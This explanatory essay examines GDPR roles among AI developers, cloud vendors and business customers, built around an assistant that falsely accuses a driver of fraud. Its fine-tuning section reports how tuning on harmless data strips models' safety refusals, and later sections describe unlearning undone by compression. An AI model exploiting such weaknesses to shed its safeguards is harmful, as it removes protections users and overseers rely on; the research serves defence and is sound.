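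If the false accusation came from a personal Claude account, the man could therefore write to Anthropic and expect a reply. If it came from a business customer's assistant, Anthropic would forward his request to that customer and might tell him to contact the customer himself, even though Anthropic can change the model in both cases. OpenAI won't answer such a request without the customer's authorisation.

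Anthropic's January 2026 policy stated that the commercial customer is the controller when Anthropic works on the customer's behalf. The July version omits that sentence. The omission probably changes little, because Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) limits the changes to consumer accounts and the addendum for businesses still assigns the controller and processor roles.

### Abuse monitoring and Article 28(10)

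Providers also check business conversations for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) introduced a stricter rule on 9 June for its most capable models, the "Mythos class". Anthropic requires prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, even for customers whose contracts otherwise provide for no retention.

Some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and each may look harmless alone. Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of reviewers can read them in controlled circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log records each access.

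According to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic keeps flagged conversations longer than others, for up to two years, and keeps their safety scores for up to seven. It applies its own retention rules to flagged chats even if an enterprise customer has chosen a shorter period.

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaches the regulation by determining the purposes and means of some processing is treated as the controller for that processing, with all of a controller's duties, even if its contract calls it a processor.

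Anthropic can reasonably argue that it stays within its customers' instructions. Its addendum says that it handles customers' data for purposes that include maintaining the "quality, security, and integrity" of the service. Every customer accepts this, much as a bank expects its cloud provider to look for intruders. A customer that objects to retention can choose a less capable model.

The case against treating Anthropic as a processor is stronger for data that it keeps for a long time. The EDPB counts the length of storage among the essential means that a controller decides, and Anthropic chose the periods itself. Anthropic also looks for espionage and extortion across many customers, which protects the public and Anthropic at least as much as the customer whose prompts it stores. Even after a contract ends, Anthropic may keep data "necessary to combat harmful use of the Services". Article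 28(3) lets a processor keep personal data at that point only if EU or national law requires it. OpenAI's addendum has an exception for legal requirements but none for harmful use.

Treating Anthropic as a controller for its monitoring wouldn't make the monitoring unlawful, because Anthropic might rely on legitimate interests. Controller status might also suit the monitoring's purpose better, because a processor has to delete data when its customer tells it to, and a customer using the model to extort money would want to give that instruction. The accused man would benefit little. He could ask Anthropic for the stored conversation about him, but that wouldn't make the assistant's next answer more accurate.

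### Anthropic's models inside Microsoft Copilot

When Microsoft added Claude models to its Copilot assistant in September 2025, its customer agreements did not cover them. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, quoted Microsoft as saying that an organisation that chose Claude was choosing to share its data with Anthropic under Anthropic's terms.

On 7 January 2026 Anthropic became a sub-processor of Microsoft, which brought Claude under Microsoft's product terms and data protection addendum. Legally, a Copilot customer now had one supplier, Microsoft, with Anthropic as its subcontractor. The data still left Microsoft's own systems. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that it went to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mainly in the United States, so the chain includes at least one more company.

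This processing takes place outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe, so Microsoft turned Claude off by default for customers in the EU, the UK and the EFTA countries. It later added a separate setting for Claude in some Office applications, and that setting is on by default for European organisations that joined after 25 March 2026. By the contract's logic, an administrator at one of these organisations who leaves the setting unchanged has instructed Microsoft to send data to Anthropic.

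The arrangement changed again with Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model from June 2026. Microsoft offers it as a preview, with Anthropic as an "independent data processor" rather than Microsoft's sub-processor. Microsoft uses this term, which is not a GDPR category, for a company that contracts directly with the customer and handles data under its own commitments. So an organisation can have Anthropic as a sub-processor for one Claude model and as a direct supplier for another in the same product.

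Microsoft keeps Fable 5 off unless an administrator enables it, and warns that "the model provider, not Microsoft, controls how data is stored and processed". That is an odd way to describe Anthropic if it is a processor. The wording may be imprecise, but an authority investigating Anthropic's role could well quote it. PCMag's *Microsoft Restricts Employees' Claude Access Over Data Retention* (2026) reported that Microsoft had also restricted Fable 5 in its internal tools while its lawyers examined the data retention policy, a review that few customers have the lawyers to carry out.

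### How an instruction or a complaint travels

If the insurer had built its assistant with an ordinary Claude model in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making assistants, the insurer would be the controller, Microsoft its processor and Anthropic the sub-processor.

The insurer can carry out some instructions without anyone else's cooperation. It can tell the assistant never to discuss a named person's criminal record, and the software will send that text to Claude with each question. It can also switch Claude off for the whole organisation. But an instruction to correct the model itself has to go through Microsoft to Anthropic, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises in its standard addendum to change a model at a customer's request. Anthropic offers "reasonable and timely assistance" with people's requests. The requirements Microsoft describes for its AI sub-processors concern security,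 privacy and how they may use data.

A complaint from the accused man would probably go like this:

1. He writes to the insurer, which normally has a month to respond.
2. The insurer blocks his name in the assistant and reports the fault to Microsoft.
3. Microsoft checks whether the claim came from the insurer's documents, from its own software or from the model. If it suspects the model, it contacts Anthropic.
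4. Anthropic decides whether to add a filter, adjust a later version or do nothing, and its answer returns by the same route.

He might instead start with Anthropic, since it made the model. If Anthropic's private agreement with Microsoft resembles the standard addendum, Anthropic would forward his letter to its customer, Microsoft, which would have to send it on to the insurer. The complaint could then come back weeks later as a support request to Anthropic, the company that can change the model.

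Anthropic's addendum requires the company to tell the customer about a security breach within 48 hours of becoming aware of it, but sets no deadline for correcting a false statement about a person.

It can also be hard to tell whose model made a mistake. Copilot's Researcher tool may write a report with one model and check it with another. In July 2026 Microsoft enabled models that OpenAI runs on its own infrastructure, alongside the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs itself. Directions on Microsoft (2026) found it unclear how customers would tell the two apart in Copilot's menu.

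Other chains put the companies in a different order. Bryter, a software vendor, names Anthropic as its own sub-processor in its *Addendum Claude* and reaches the model through Microsoft Foundry. Bryter states that Microsoft only supplies the infrastructure and doesn't process the content. Bryter and Anthropic would then have to deal with any fault in the model, even though Microsoft might do the billing.

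### What a controller must check

Under the EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024* (2024), a controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available, however long the chain is. It must also check that each one offers sufficient guarantees, and check more thoroughly where the risk to people is higher. It can use information from its own processor and doesn't have to routinely collect every contract in the chain. But it remains responsible, and should ask further questions if the information is incomplete or looks wrong.

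The insurer could do much of this with the list of sub-processors that Microsoft publishes. Keeping up with changes is harder. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* describes a shorter, 30-day notice period for sub-processors that support AI features. OpenAI also gives customers 30 days to object to a new sub-processor, after which either side may end the affected service if they can't agree. Anthropic allows 15 days and treats silence as consent. If a software company buys from Anthropic and takes ten days to pass on the notice, the insurer has five days left to investigate the new sub-processor.

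These checks also tend to miss the fault in the insurer's case, because the evidence on offer is mostly about security. Anthropic, for example, will provide audit reports and certificates on request, and its customers may carry out their own audit at their own expense, normally no more than once a year. A developer could pass every such audit even if its model invented criminal convictions. The guarantees should cover accuracy as well as security, so a controller could fairly ask how the developer deals with false statements about people.

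### The pupil and Microsoft 365 Education

An Austrian case concerned a customer that was nominally the controller but lacked information about how the data was processed. In June 2024 noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority, the DSB, on behalf of a pupil whose school used Microsoft 365 Education. The pupil had asked for access to her data, and Microsoft referred her to the school, which knew little about what Microsoft did with the data.

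In October 2025 the DSB decided largely in her favour. According to noyb, it found that Microsoft had violated her right of access and had used tracking cookies unlawfully. It ordered Microsoft to give her full information, including an explanation of what it meant by purposes such as "business modelling". The DSB also rejected the argument that Microsoft's Irish subsidiary was responsible for the product, finding that the relevant decisions came from the United States.

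The school could not realistically instruct Microsoft. It hadn't written the terms or designed the cookies, and it could not describe processing it had never seen. In the EDPB's cloud storage example, a customer's weak bargaining power doesn't make the provider a controller, so it probably didn't decide this case by itself. Microsoft had also used the pupil's data for its own purposes. It still describes its processing as partly on customers' instructions and partly "for business operations".

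A developer that keeps flagged conversations for two years is in a similar position to Microsoft. If the accused man asked what data the developer held about him, the insurer could not check the developer's systems, and the developer would take a risk by sending him back to the insurer. The decision helps him less with the false answer itself. Microsoft could comply by disclosing information it already had and ending the tracking, but a developer ordered to stop a model from repeating an accusation would have to find a fix that works.

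## Fine-tuning and reusing customer data to improve a model

Fine-tuning is one possible fix for a model that repeats an accusation. Many companies also use it to adapt a general model to their own work, and their examples, such as old letters to customers, often contain personal data. *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* (June 2026), a report by the Swedish supervisory authority, IMY, on companies' roles in fine-tuning, describes the usual steps. Engineers collect examples, correct errors, remove irrelevant material and check for personal data. They then add the answers the model should give, train the model on the result, and test it on examples not used in training.

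Fine-tuning takes far less time than training a model from scratch because the model reuses patterns it has already learned. The model can also retain old mistakes for the same reason. IMY warns that a fine-tuned model may reproduce information from the fine-tuning examples and, in some situations, from the original training data.

### How fine-tuning affects safety behaviour

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they release it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several studies in which later fine-tuning weakened this training, even when the new examples were harmless. One explanation in those studies is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the weights.

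In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), each on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests in a standard test that received unsafe answers rose from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent for Llama and from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent for Qwen. Versions with extra safety training gave no unsafe answers before fine-tuning, but after training on the same 100 examples they gave unsafe answers to between 59.6 and 85.7 per cent of the requests.

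A customer can't reliably avoid the problem by choosing its examples carefully. When the researchers tuned the Llama model on examples selected to interfere as little as possible with its safety training, it still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

The tuning method made more difference. LoRA, a common technique, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of additional ones. With LoRA, the Llama model gave unsafe answers to only 2.4 per cent of requests after 100 examples but 44.8 per cent after 5,000, although it had lost little of its general knowledge. Changing all the weights did more obvious damage. After 5,000 examples, the Llama model scored 28 per cent on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, barely better than guessing, and a company that tested it at all would probably reject it. The LoRA result may be more worrying for a business, because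 the model would seem to work normally in an ordinary product test.

Fine-tuning can also repair the damage. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero after the 100-example tuning, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example tuning. They conclude that the tuned models could still recognise a harmful request, but recognising it no longer led them to refuse. As evidence, they report that starting the answer with an apology cut one model's unsafe answers from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent without retraining.

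Both models are much smaller than those behind the main commercial services, so the exact figures may not carry over. The results also concern refusals, which are a general behaviour. A few dozen examples might train the insurer's assistant to decline questions about other people's criminal records, but the results give much less reason to expect that fine-tuning could remove one piece of false information about one man without changing anything else.

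### Eggsplain and its customers

Eggsplain is a Swedish company that sells servers and runs an app store for AI applications built on other companies' models. IMY advised it for three months in a pilot scheme that offers free guidance, mainly to small and medium-sized organisations. The report examines four arrangements a supplier like Eggsplain might have with its customers.

In the simplest case, the supplier distributes an application without any tuning. The supplier normally has no GDPR role in the customer's use of the application, as long as it doesn't handle personal data there or decide how the customer uses it. It may still be a controller for its own records, such as user accounts, licences and invoices.

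In the second arrangement, the supplier tunes a model on its own initiative and offers it to many customers. The supplier decides whether to tune the model, which data to use and how to sell the result, so it is normally the controller for any personal data involved.

A supplier that tunes a model for one customer is normally a processor. IMY expects the customer to set the purpose, select or supply the training data, and say what the supplier should optimise the model for or check it against. The customer also sets the limits for training and testing. The supplier contributes its expertise and may choose tools, working methods and some technical settings.

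Finally, the two companies may develop an application together. They are joint controllers if they both influence why they use personal data and make the essential decisions together, such as which categories to use and what to do with the finished model. A shared commercial interest is not enough. The arrangement can also change. If a supplier tunes a model for one hospital as its processor, and the two later decide to turn it into a product for other hospitals, IMY would assess the second project separately.

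These roles work quite well for errors that come from the tuning. Suppose the insurer gives the software company 4,000 old claim files to tune an open-weight model for its assistant. One file contains an employee's unproven suspicion that the other driver committed fraud, and the tuned model repeats it as fact. The insurer is the controller, and it can remove the file and order a new version. If the software company had instead tuned one model for all its insurance clients, it would be the controller and could correct the model for everyone. The roles work much less well if the accusation came from the base model, because the company that trained that model takes no part in either arrangement.

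Another weakness of the third arrangement is that it can miss side effects on safety, because the customer decides what to check the model against. An insurer that wants accurate summaries of its policies will probably ask for those summaries to be tested, and may not know that 100 harmless examples could make the assistant more likely to answer questions it used to refuse. The software company is more likely to know, but as a processor it has no direct duty under the GDPR to design the assistant with this risk in mind. A sensible customer would therefore include refusals in its instructions for testing.

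### How much control the customer needs

The ICO's first scenario also covers the tuning done before company A runs a model for company B. In row 5, B sends its customers' data to A to tune Core, A's base model. B is the controller, and A is most likely a processor if it acts on B's behalf and B can verify that A offers sufficient guarantees.

Row 6 covers tuning the model and uses the same test as row 7, which covers running the tuned model. A is a processor only if B has meaningful influence over the overarching decisions. Otherwise, A and B may be joint controllers.

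| Arrangement | IMY | ICO |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier tunes a model for its own product | Supplier is the controller | Supplier is the controller |
| Supplier tunes a model for one customer | Customer is the controller and supplier the processor, if the customer sets the purpose, data and targets | The same, if the customer also has meaningful influence over the overarching decisions; otherwise they may be joint controllers |
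| Both develop the model | Joint controllers if both influence the purpose and essential means | Joint controllers if their purposes and means are inextricably linked |
| Supplier reuses the data for its general model | Supplier is the controller if it does so for its own purposes | Supplier is a separate controller and needs an arrangement with the customer |

IMY and the ICO both start from the purpose of the tuning and let a processor make technical choices. They seem to differ on how much control a customer needs before it is the only controller. IMY looks at whether the customer defined the job and the data, while the ICO also considers whether the customer can understand and influence the decisions behind the processing.

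The difference would matter for a company that tunes a closed model through its developer's service. The company might upload 500 letters, choose between two settings and receive a tuned version whose base model it can't inspect. Under the Swedish approach, there is a good case that the company is the sole controller, because it chose the purpose and the examples. Joint control arises in the Swedish report when both companies have a real say. Under the British approach, the company may share control with the developer because its own influence is so limited.

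The ICO's position gives more duties to the company that can change the base model. The Swedish position is easier to apply, though perhaps less so than its four scenarios suggest. The legal website datenrecht.ch finds it unclear whether companies can distinguish between them so precisely in practice. A supplier that tunes models for five insurers in turn can remain a processor if it improves by refining its methods, but if it keeps the first insurer's letters to tune the fifth insurer's model, it is pursuing a purpose of its own.

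### Failures the provider can see but may not use

Row 8 covers what people type into B's tuned model, which A would like to use to train later versions of Core. If A tuned the model as B's processor, the ICO says A can do this only if B agrees to hand over the data, with each company acting as a separate controller. If A and B were joint controllers for the tuning, A is a separate controller for the later training and needs a data-sharing arrangement with B.

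Some respondents to the consultation argued that a developer could remain a processor while improving its own model, because its customers would benefit too. The ICO rejected this because the developer would still be pursuing its own purposes.

That follows from the definitions, but it makes safety work harder. A provider can learn from business conversations how its model fails in real work. The insurer might report one conviction that its assistant invented, while the provider's servers hold forty similar errors from other customers' assistants. Only the provider could find the pattern and correct the model, but as a processor it may use each customer's conversations only as that customer instructs. If it studies all forty to improve its general model, it needs its own lawful basis.

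Some repair work remains open to a processor. IMY distinguishes between several kinds of technical support:

- A supplier that analyses old support tickets to improve its own customer service is normally a controller, even though customers originally sent the information to get a problem solved.
- A supplier that answers support questions on a company's behalf, using that company's customer database, is normally its processor.
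- A supplier that fixes a software fault and sees personal data only briefly and incidentally may have no GDPR role in that work.

A provider that investigates an insurer's complaint and adjusts the insurer's AI assistant would be acting on the insurer's behalf, as a processor. If it keeps the complaint to train next year's model, it is closer to acting for its own purposes, as a controller.

The EU Court of Justice has considered the use of customer data to correct errors, though not by a processor. After a server failure in April 2018, the Hungarian internet and television company Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It forgot to delete the copy, and in September 2019 an ethical hacker told the company that he had accessed it. Hungary's data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000.

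In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the Court held that a controller may copy customer data to test a system and correct errors if this is compatible with the reason it collected the data. The Court saw a specific link between the two purposes in Digi's case, because errors in the database could disrupt the service that subscribers had paid for. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* emphasises the same link. But a controller may keep the copy only as long as the testing and correction require, and it made no difference that Digi had forgotten to delete it.

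The ruling gives a provider more support for using customer data to examine a failure than for training on that data. Digi was the controller of its subscribers' data and was repairing a system that served those subscribers. A model provider would be using data from one company's customers to improve a product for everyone. Digi could also have deleted its test database as soon as the repair was finished. A provider can delete a test file too, but if it trains on a conversation, the weights may retain information that it can't remove.

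Denmark's data protection authority ordered 53 municipalities to change their practice in a case about schools' use of Google's Chromebooks and other services, according to TechSpot's *Denmark authorities want schools to stop sending student data to Google*. IAPP reports that the schools may share pupils' data so that Google can provide its services and make them more secure, but not so that it can maintain and improve them or measure how well new functions perform.

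ComplyCloud, a compliance company, adds that a public authority needs a separate legal basis to hand over data that a provider will use to improve its own applications. By analogy, a school could probably let a provider investigate how its model leaked one pupil's data to another. The school would find it harder to justify sharing conversations to make the model's answers more accurate, because that looks like ordinary improvement of a service.

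### Ways to learn from customers' failures

Some providers try to solve the problem with terms in which the customer instructs them to reuse its data, as Microsoft does for Dragon Copilot. Lewis Silkin's *CNIL Opines on Processors' Ability to Reuse Personal Data* (2022) describes an older version, in which processors said their customers had instructed them to anonymise data, which they then used for their own purposes. These clauses look weak under the ICO's reasoning, because an instruction doesn't change whose purpose the training serves.

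A narrower instruction is more convincing. The insurer could tell the developer to study the conversation about the other driver, reproduce the error and prevent it in the insurer's assistant, all of which serves the insurer. The developer's engineers may learn from this work that their model tends to invent convictions when someone asks about a claim. That lesson is not information about any particular person, so they could also use it to improve the model for other customers.

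If the provider wants the conversations themselves, it can ask to become a *separate controller*. France's CNIL set out how this should work in January 2022. The customer must first check whether the new use is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data, and must refuse if it is not. datenrecht.ch's *CNIL* explains that the customer must do this for each particular use and can't give general permission in advance. The permission must also be in writing. In principle, the customer must tell the people whose data is involved, although it can delegate this to the provider.

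The CNIL accepts that a processor's use of data to improve its cloud services might be compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. According to Baker McKenzie's *French data protection authority issues guidance on the reuse of personal data*, this would depend on suitable guarantees, such as anonymising the data if the processor doesn't need to identify anyone. The CNIL thinks advertising would be much harder to justify.

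These conditions are demanding for the insurer's conversations. The compatibility test includes whether the data relates to criminal convictions, and a conversation about an invented conviction may be treated with the same caution. The insurer would also need to inform the other driver, for whom it may have only a name. It may see little reason to go to this trouble. Lewis Silkin expects many controllers to refuse unless the reuse is obviously compatible with the service and benefits them. A provider with thousands of business customers could therefore be left improving its model with data from only the few that agree.

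An *anonymised report* avoids much of this. The insurer, or the developer on its instructions, could record that the assistant invented a fraud conviction for a private individual after a customer asked about a collision. That would probably reveal a general weakness, and reports from forty customers would show how common it is. The main drawback is that the report omits the name, so the developer can't reproduce an error that the model makes about only one man, perhaps because it has confused him with someone else.

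Removing personal data from a conversation also takes more than deleting the names. The driver's neighbours might recognise him from a description of the collision, its date and the village where it happened. Making the report requires processing the original conversation, which the customer still needs to authorise.

Developers can avoid using real people's data by writing *synthetic test cases*. They could give the model a thousand invented collisions and drivers, count how often it adds a criminal record, and then train it on invented examples of better answers. The work of Guo and colleagues offers some support for this. The 10,000-example dataset they used for extra safety training didn't depend on a company's customer traffic, because it paired harmful prompts from an existing research dataset with refusals written by another AI model.

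Synthetic cases work best for errors that someone has already noticed, because real customers paste in badly scanned letters, change the subject halfway through and ask questions that no test designer would think of. Combining methods is therefore more promising than using any one alone. The insurer reports what went wrong without identifying anyone, and the developer turns the report into synthetic cases. The developer needs the original conversation only when the fault depends on a real name. This approach is slower than training directly on customer traffic, and it relies on customers to notice and report errors.

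### Personal accounts, human reviewers and private messages

Providers have more freedom with conversations from personal accounts, for which they are controllers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers. One aim was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users and agree with them. Sycophancy can be a serious safety fault, and several lawsuits claim that an excessively sycophantic OpenAI model contributed to users' suicides.

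The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before they read the conversations, but it admitted to Cox that sensitive details can get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. OpenAI acknowledges in the documentation for its privacy filter that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and may remove too little when it has limited context. Anthropic also uses human reviewers for users who have switched on the relevant setting.

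Constantin relies on *EDPS v SRB* to argue that OpenAI had to inform users when it collected their conversations, whether or not a contractor could identify them. OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it told users about human review, and pointed to a help page only after he had published his report. A help page may be enough if OpenAI brought it to users' attention at the right time, but few people look for one before they start a conversation.

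Providers that learn mainly from personal accounts may miss problems that occur only in business products, such as errors in processing other people's insurance claims, which consumers rarely ask ChatGPT to do. The GDPR's controller and processor roles thus encourage providers to learn from consumers, who may have written about their health or marriage, rather than from business conversations that might reveal a specific fault with less intrusion on anyone's privacy.

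Being a controller doesn't make every use of data lawful. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that several large technology companies had planned to train models on data from private messages, which they would have obtained when users connected an AI agent or similar tool to their email or messaging accounts. The Commission told them that this would be a serious intrusion and would not comply with the GDPR. The companies, which it did not name, promised not to do it.

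The Data Protection Commission was particularly concerned about people who write to someone who uses an AI agent, without knowing that the agent may read their messages. The other driver is in a similar position when a stranger types his name into the insurer's assistant. Neither chose to use the product or can easily opt out of training on conversations in someone else's account. The Commission also told the companies not to train on special category data, such as health information, unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several have made commitments on this too, but discussions continue.

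An agent may misunderstand an email and send a confidential document to the wrong person. After this statement, a company under Irish supervision would take a considerable risk by training its model on that email, even to prevent the same mistake. It could instead train on an invented email with the same ambiguity. The statement deals with training and doesn't settle whether an engineer may look at the original message to find out what went wrong. *Digi* suggests that a short investigation could be easier to justify, at least if the user has asked for help.

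### A duty to fix faults under the contract

A company's duty to repair a model may come from a contract or other law as well as from its role under the GDPR. IMY distinguishes between these sources at the end of its report on Eggsplain. If a supplier has promised a certain function or level of security and the product doesn't deliver it, the customer may be able to claim breach of contract, demand a repair or seek damages. The GDPR doesn't normally decide such claims by itself, although it may influence what the parties put in their contract.

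A contract could fill part of the gap left by the software company's role as a processor. The insurer might require the company to test the assistant's refusals after every round of tuning, investigate false statements about named people within five working days, and supply a corrected version at no extra charge. The software company would then have to make the repair even though the GDPR makes the insurer responsible for accuracy. It could retune an open-weight model, but for a closed one it would need similar promises from the developer, whose standard terms are unlikely to contain them. The other driver is not a party to any of these contracts, so he would normally have to rely on the insurer to enforce them.

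## Tracing a faulty output to the company that can fix it

The man accused of fraud also has rights under the GDPR. Under Article 16, he can demand that the insurer correct inaccurate data about him without undue delay. Under Article 17, he can demand erasure on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing. Article 18 lets him restrict the use of the data while the insurer checks its accuracy. If his letter arrives on 1 March, the insurer normally has until 1 April to tell him what it has done, or to explain why it refuses and where he can complain. The insurer can take two more months if the request is complex.

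The insurer probably has a log of the conversation, which it can easily correct or delete. Article 19 then requires it to tell the customer who asked about her collision. It has her address, but no list of the friends she told.

Deleting the log doesn't prevent the model from repeating the error tomorrow, though. Articles 16 and 17 fit this problem awkwardly because they concern data that a company already holds, and tomorrow's answer doesn't exist yet. The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) is a better basis, since it requires the controller to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB applies this principle to a model's output as well as its training data, and says controllers should consider the final result of training and minimise the risk of incorrect answers. What the man can demand therefore depends on which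 repairs are reasonable and which company has to make them.

### What each company owes him

If the developer is a processor, the insurer decides on the man's request and answers it. Under Article 28(3)(e), the developer must help the insurer respond to such requests "insofar as this is possible". The next paragraph requires help with security, breaches and impact assessments, but neither paragraph mentions the accuracy principle. So a formal request for rectification like the man's triggers the developer's duty to help, whereas an insurer that spotted the error itself might have only its contract to rely on.

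The phrase "insofar as this is possible" also makes it easy for the developer to decline a correction, because the insurer can't check whether the correction is really impossible. If the developer is a sub-processor of the software company, the software company is fully liable to the insurer for the developer's failures, but it can't inspect the model either.

As a joint controller, the developer would itself owe the man a duty of accuracy, so it couldn't wait for instructions or do only what the insurer requested.

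The developer could also be a separate controller, responsible for its training data and for any personal data in the weights, while the insurer is responsible for the answer. The man should then write to both, although the developer may have no record of a conviction to correct. Article 28 would not entitle the insurer to the developer's help, so the insurer would have to rely on its contract or on goodwill.

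### Filters and corrected sources

Ruschemeier's article on generative AI says that a model's wrong output can't be corrected for future outputs, whereas a search engine's operator can delete or correct a reference. This is too pessimistic if the aim is to stop an assistant from repeating a particular claim, but closer to the truth if it is to guarantee that no trace of the claim is left in the weights.

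The simplest output filter replaces any answer that contains a name on a list. A more precise filter uses a second model to judge whether the answer accuses a named person of a crime. An engineer can add a name to the list in minutes, while the second model adds some cost and delay to every answer. Both kinds make mistakes. For example, a filter on the man's name may miss a misspelling, or an answer that refers only to "the other driver".

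If a model reveals special category data, such as health data, despite the controller's precautions, the EDPB says the controller should act immediately, for example by strengthening its filters or restricting certain prompts. In the longer term, the controller should consider removing the information from the model. The same approach would make sense for data about criminal convictions.

Privacy World, a blog by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, objects that filters only hide data that remains in the weights. This objection is strong when a model has memorised someone's real telephone number, because a differently worded question may get past the filter. It is weaker when a model invents a criminal conviction. If the weights hold no information about the person, all the harm comes from the false statement, and a filter that reliably blocks the statement prevents nearly all of that harm.

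Another option is to give the model better information when it answers. If the accusation came from a document in the insurer's files, correcting the document may be enough. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes a more general system, in which engineers store corrections outside the model and software retrieves the relevant ones for each question. One method, LTE, trains the model on questions that a correction covers and on others that it doesn't, so it learns when to apply the correction. The software company could maintain such a store without the developer's cooperation, but training the model to use it well requires access to the weights.

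The correction would be rather strange for a private individual, because the insurer would have to keep a note that this man has no conviction for fraud and give it to the model whenever a customer typed his name. The note would be more personal data about him, and a customer who reads that a driver has no conviction for fraud may wonder why the assistant brought it up. Telling the assistant not to discuss anyone's criminal record would be simpler and would protect other drivers too.

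### Editing the model

Model editing changes a small part of the weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. Engineers specify the answer they want, find the part of the network that most affects the current answer, and calculate a change to that part. ROME, one of the best-known methods, changes a single layer.

Editing a model takes seconds, according to *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), but it can make the model worse at answering questions unrelated to the edit. The paper measures this effect with a *locality* score, which fell from 56.73 to 23.39 after one ROME edit to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model. The model's score for applying the new information to related questions rose from 7.08 to only 17.38. An insurer that used this edit would have an assistant that was somewhat better informed on one subject but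 much worse at unrelated questions.

Repeated edits do more damage. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested up to 100 successive changes to models' medical knowledge. LoRA did well on single edits, but its accuracy fell to almost zero after 50 to 100. AlphaEdit, a newer method, still performed moderately well after 100. That is progress, but a developer with hundreds of millions of users might receive 100 justified complaints in a week.

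Even an edit that passes its tests may not have taught the model anything. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that editing can work through hidden shortcuts, much as an adversarial attack does, and that the usual benchmarks miss this because they neglect negative cases. For example, an edit might make the model say "no criminal record" whenever the man's name appears in a question, even if the customer is asking about somebody else who has one.

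### Unlearning and retraining

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of particular training examples from a model. *QUAIL* (2026) explains the basic version, in which engineers divide the data into a *forget set*, whose influence they want to remove, and a *retain set*, whose knowledge they want to keep. Ordinary training reduces the *loss* ℓ, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, by replacing the weights θ with θ − η∇ℓ, where η controls the step size. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, changes the minus to a plus for the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting those texts. Engineers then use the retain set to check that the model hasn't got worse at everything else.

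Before any of this can start, someone has to know what belongs in the forget set. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, notes that existing methods assume this is already known. His test compares the probability a model assigns to a true fact about a person with the probabilities it assigns to false alternatives, across several phrasings of the question. He ran it on 200 people and 15 models with between 410 million and 70 billion weights. The models had memorised more about people with a larger web presence.

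A developer could adapt this test to the accusation. If the model assigns "fraud" no higher probability after this man's name than after anyone else's, it has probably learned nothing about him, and the developer has no forget set to build. The fault would be a general tendency to invent convictions, which the developer would have to address with different training.

Compressing a model may restore information that unlearning had removed. Companies often *quantise* models, storing each weight with fewer bits, to make them cheaper to run. Suppose the weights range from −0.1 to 0.1. Four bits allow only 16 different values, about 0.013 apart. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.0412 to 0.0415, both numbers round to the same value, and the change disappears.

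*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that gradient-based unlearning changes each weight in an 8-billion-weight Llama model by about 0.000001, roughly 800 times too little to cross the 0.00084 gap between values in a common four-bit format. It cites an earlier finding that four-bit compression restored up to 83 per cent of the supposedly forgotten material. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on another Llama model of similar size. Eight-bit compression did no harm, but four-bit compression restored forgotten content, and no method combined strong forgetting, a useful model and resistance to compression. An auditor who tested only the full-precision model could approve a repair that had already failed in the version customers were using.

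Newer unlearning methods lose less of their effect when a model is compressed. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a score for word-for-word memorisation of news articles rose from 1.10 to 5.79 after four-bit compression, and the score for books stayed below 1. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports much more durable forgetting with comparable usefulness. Its method looks for weights at which small changes, such as rounding, have little effect on what the model has forgotten.

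But some unlearning only hides information instead of erasing it. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to forget private information. As training went on, the model's normal answers revealed less of it, but a special method of reading out the model's predictions recovered more, because the training had inverted the information. Other settings resisted this attack. The attack requires access to the model's internals, which a customer typing questions into the insurer's website doesn't have, so it matters most for open-weight models.

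These experiments mostly concern text or facts that were in the training data, so they provide little evidence about a criminal conviction that the model made up. A good score on a set of news articles also doesn't mean that a developer can remove one statement about one man.

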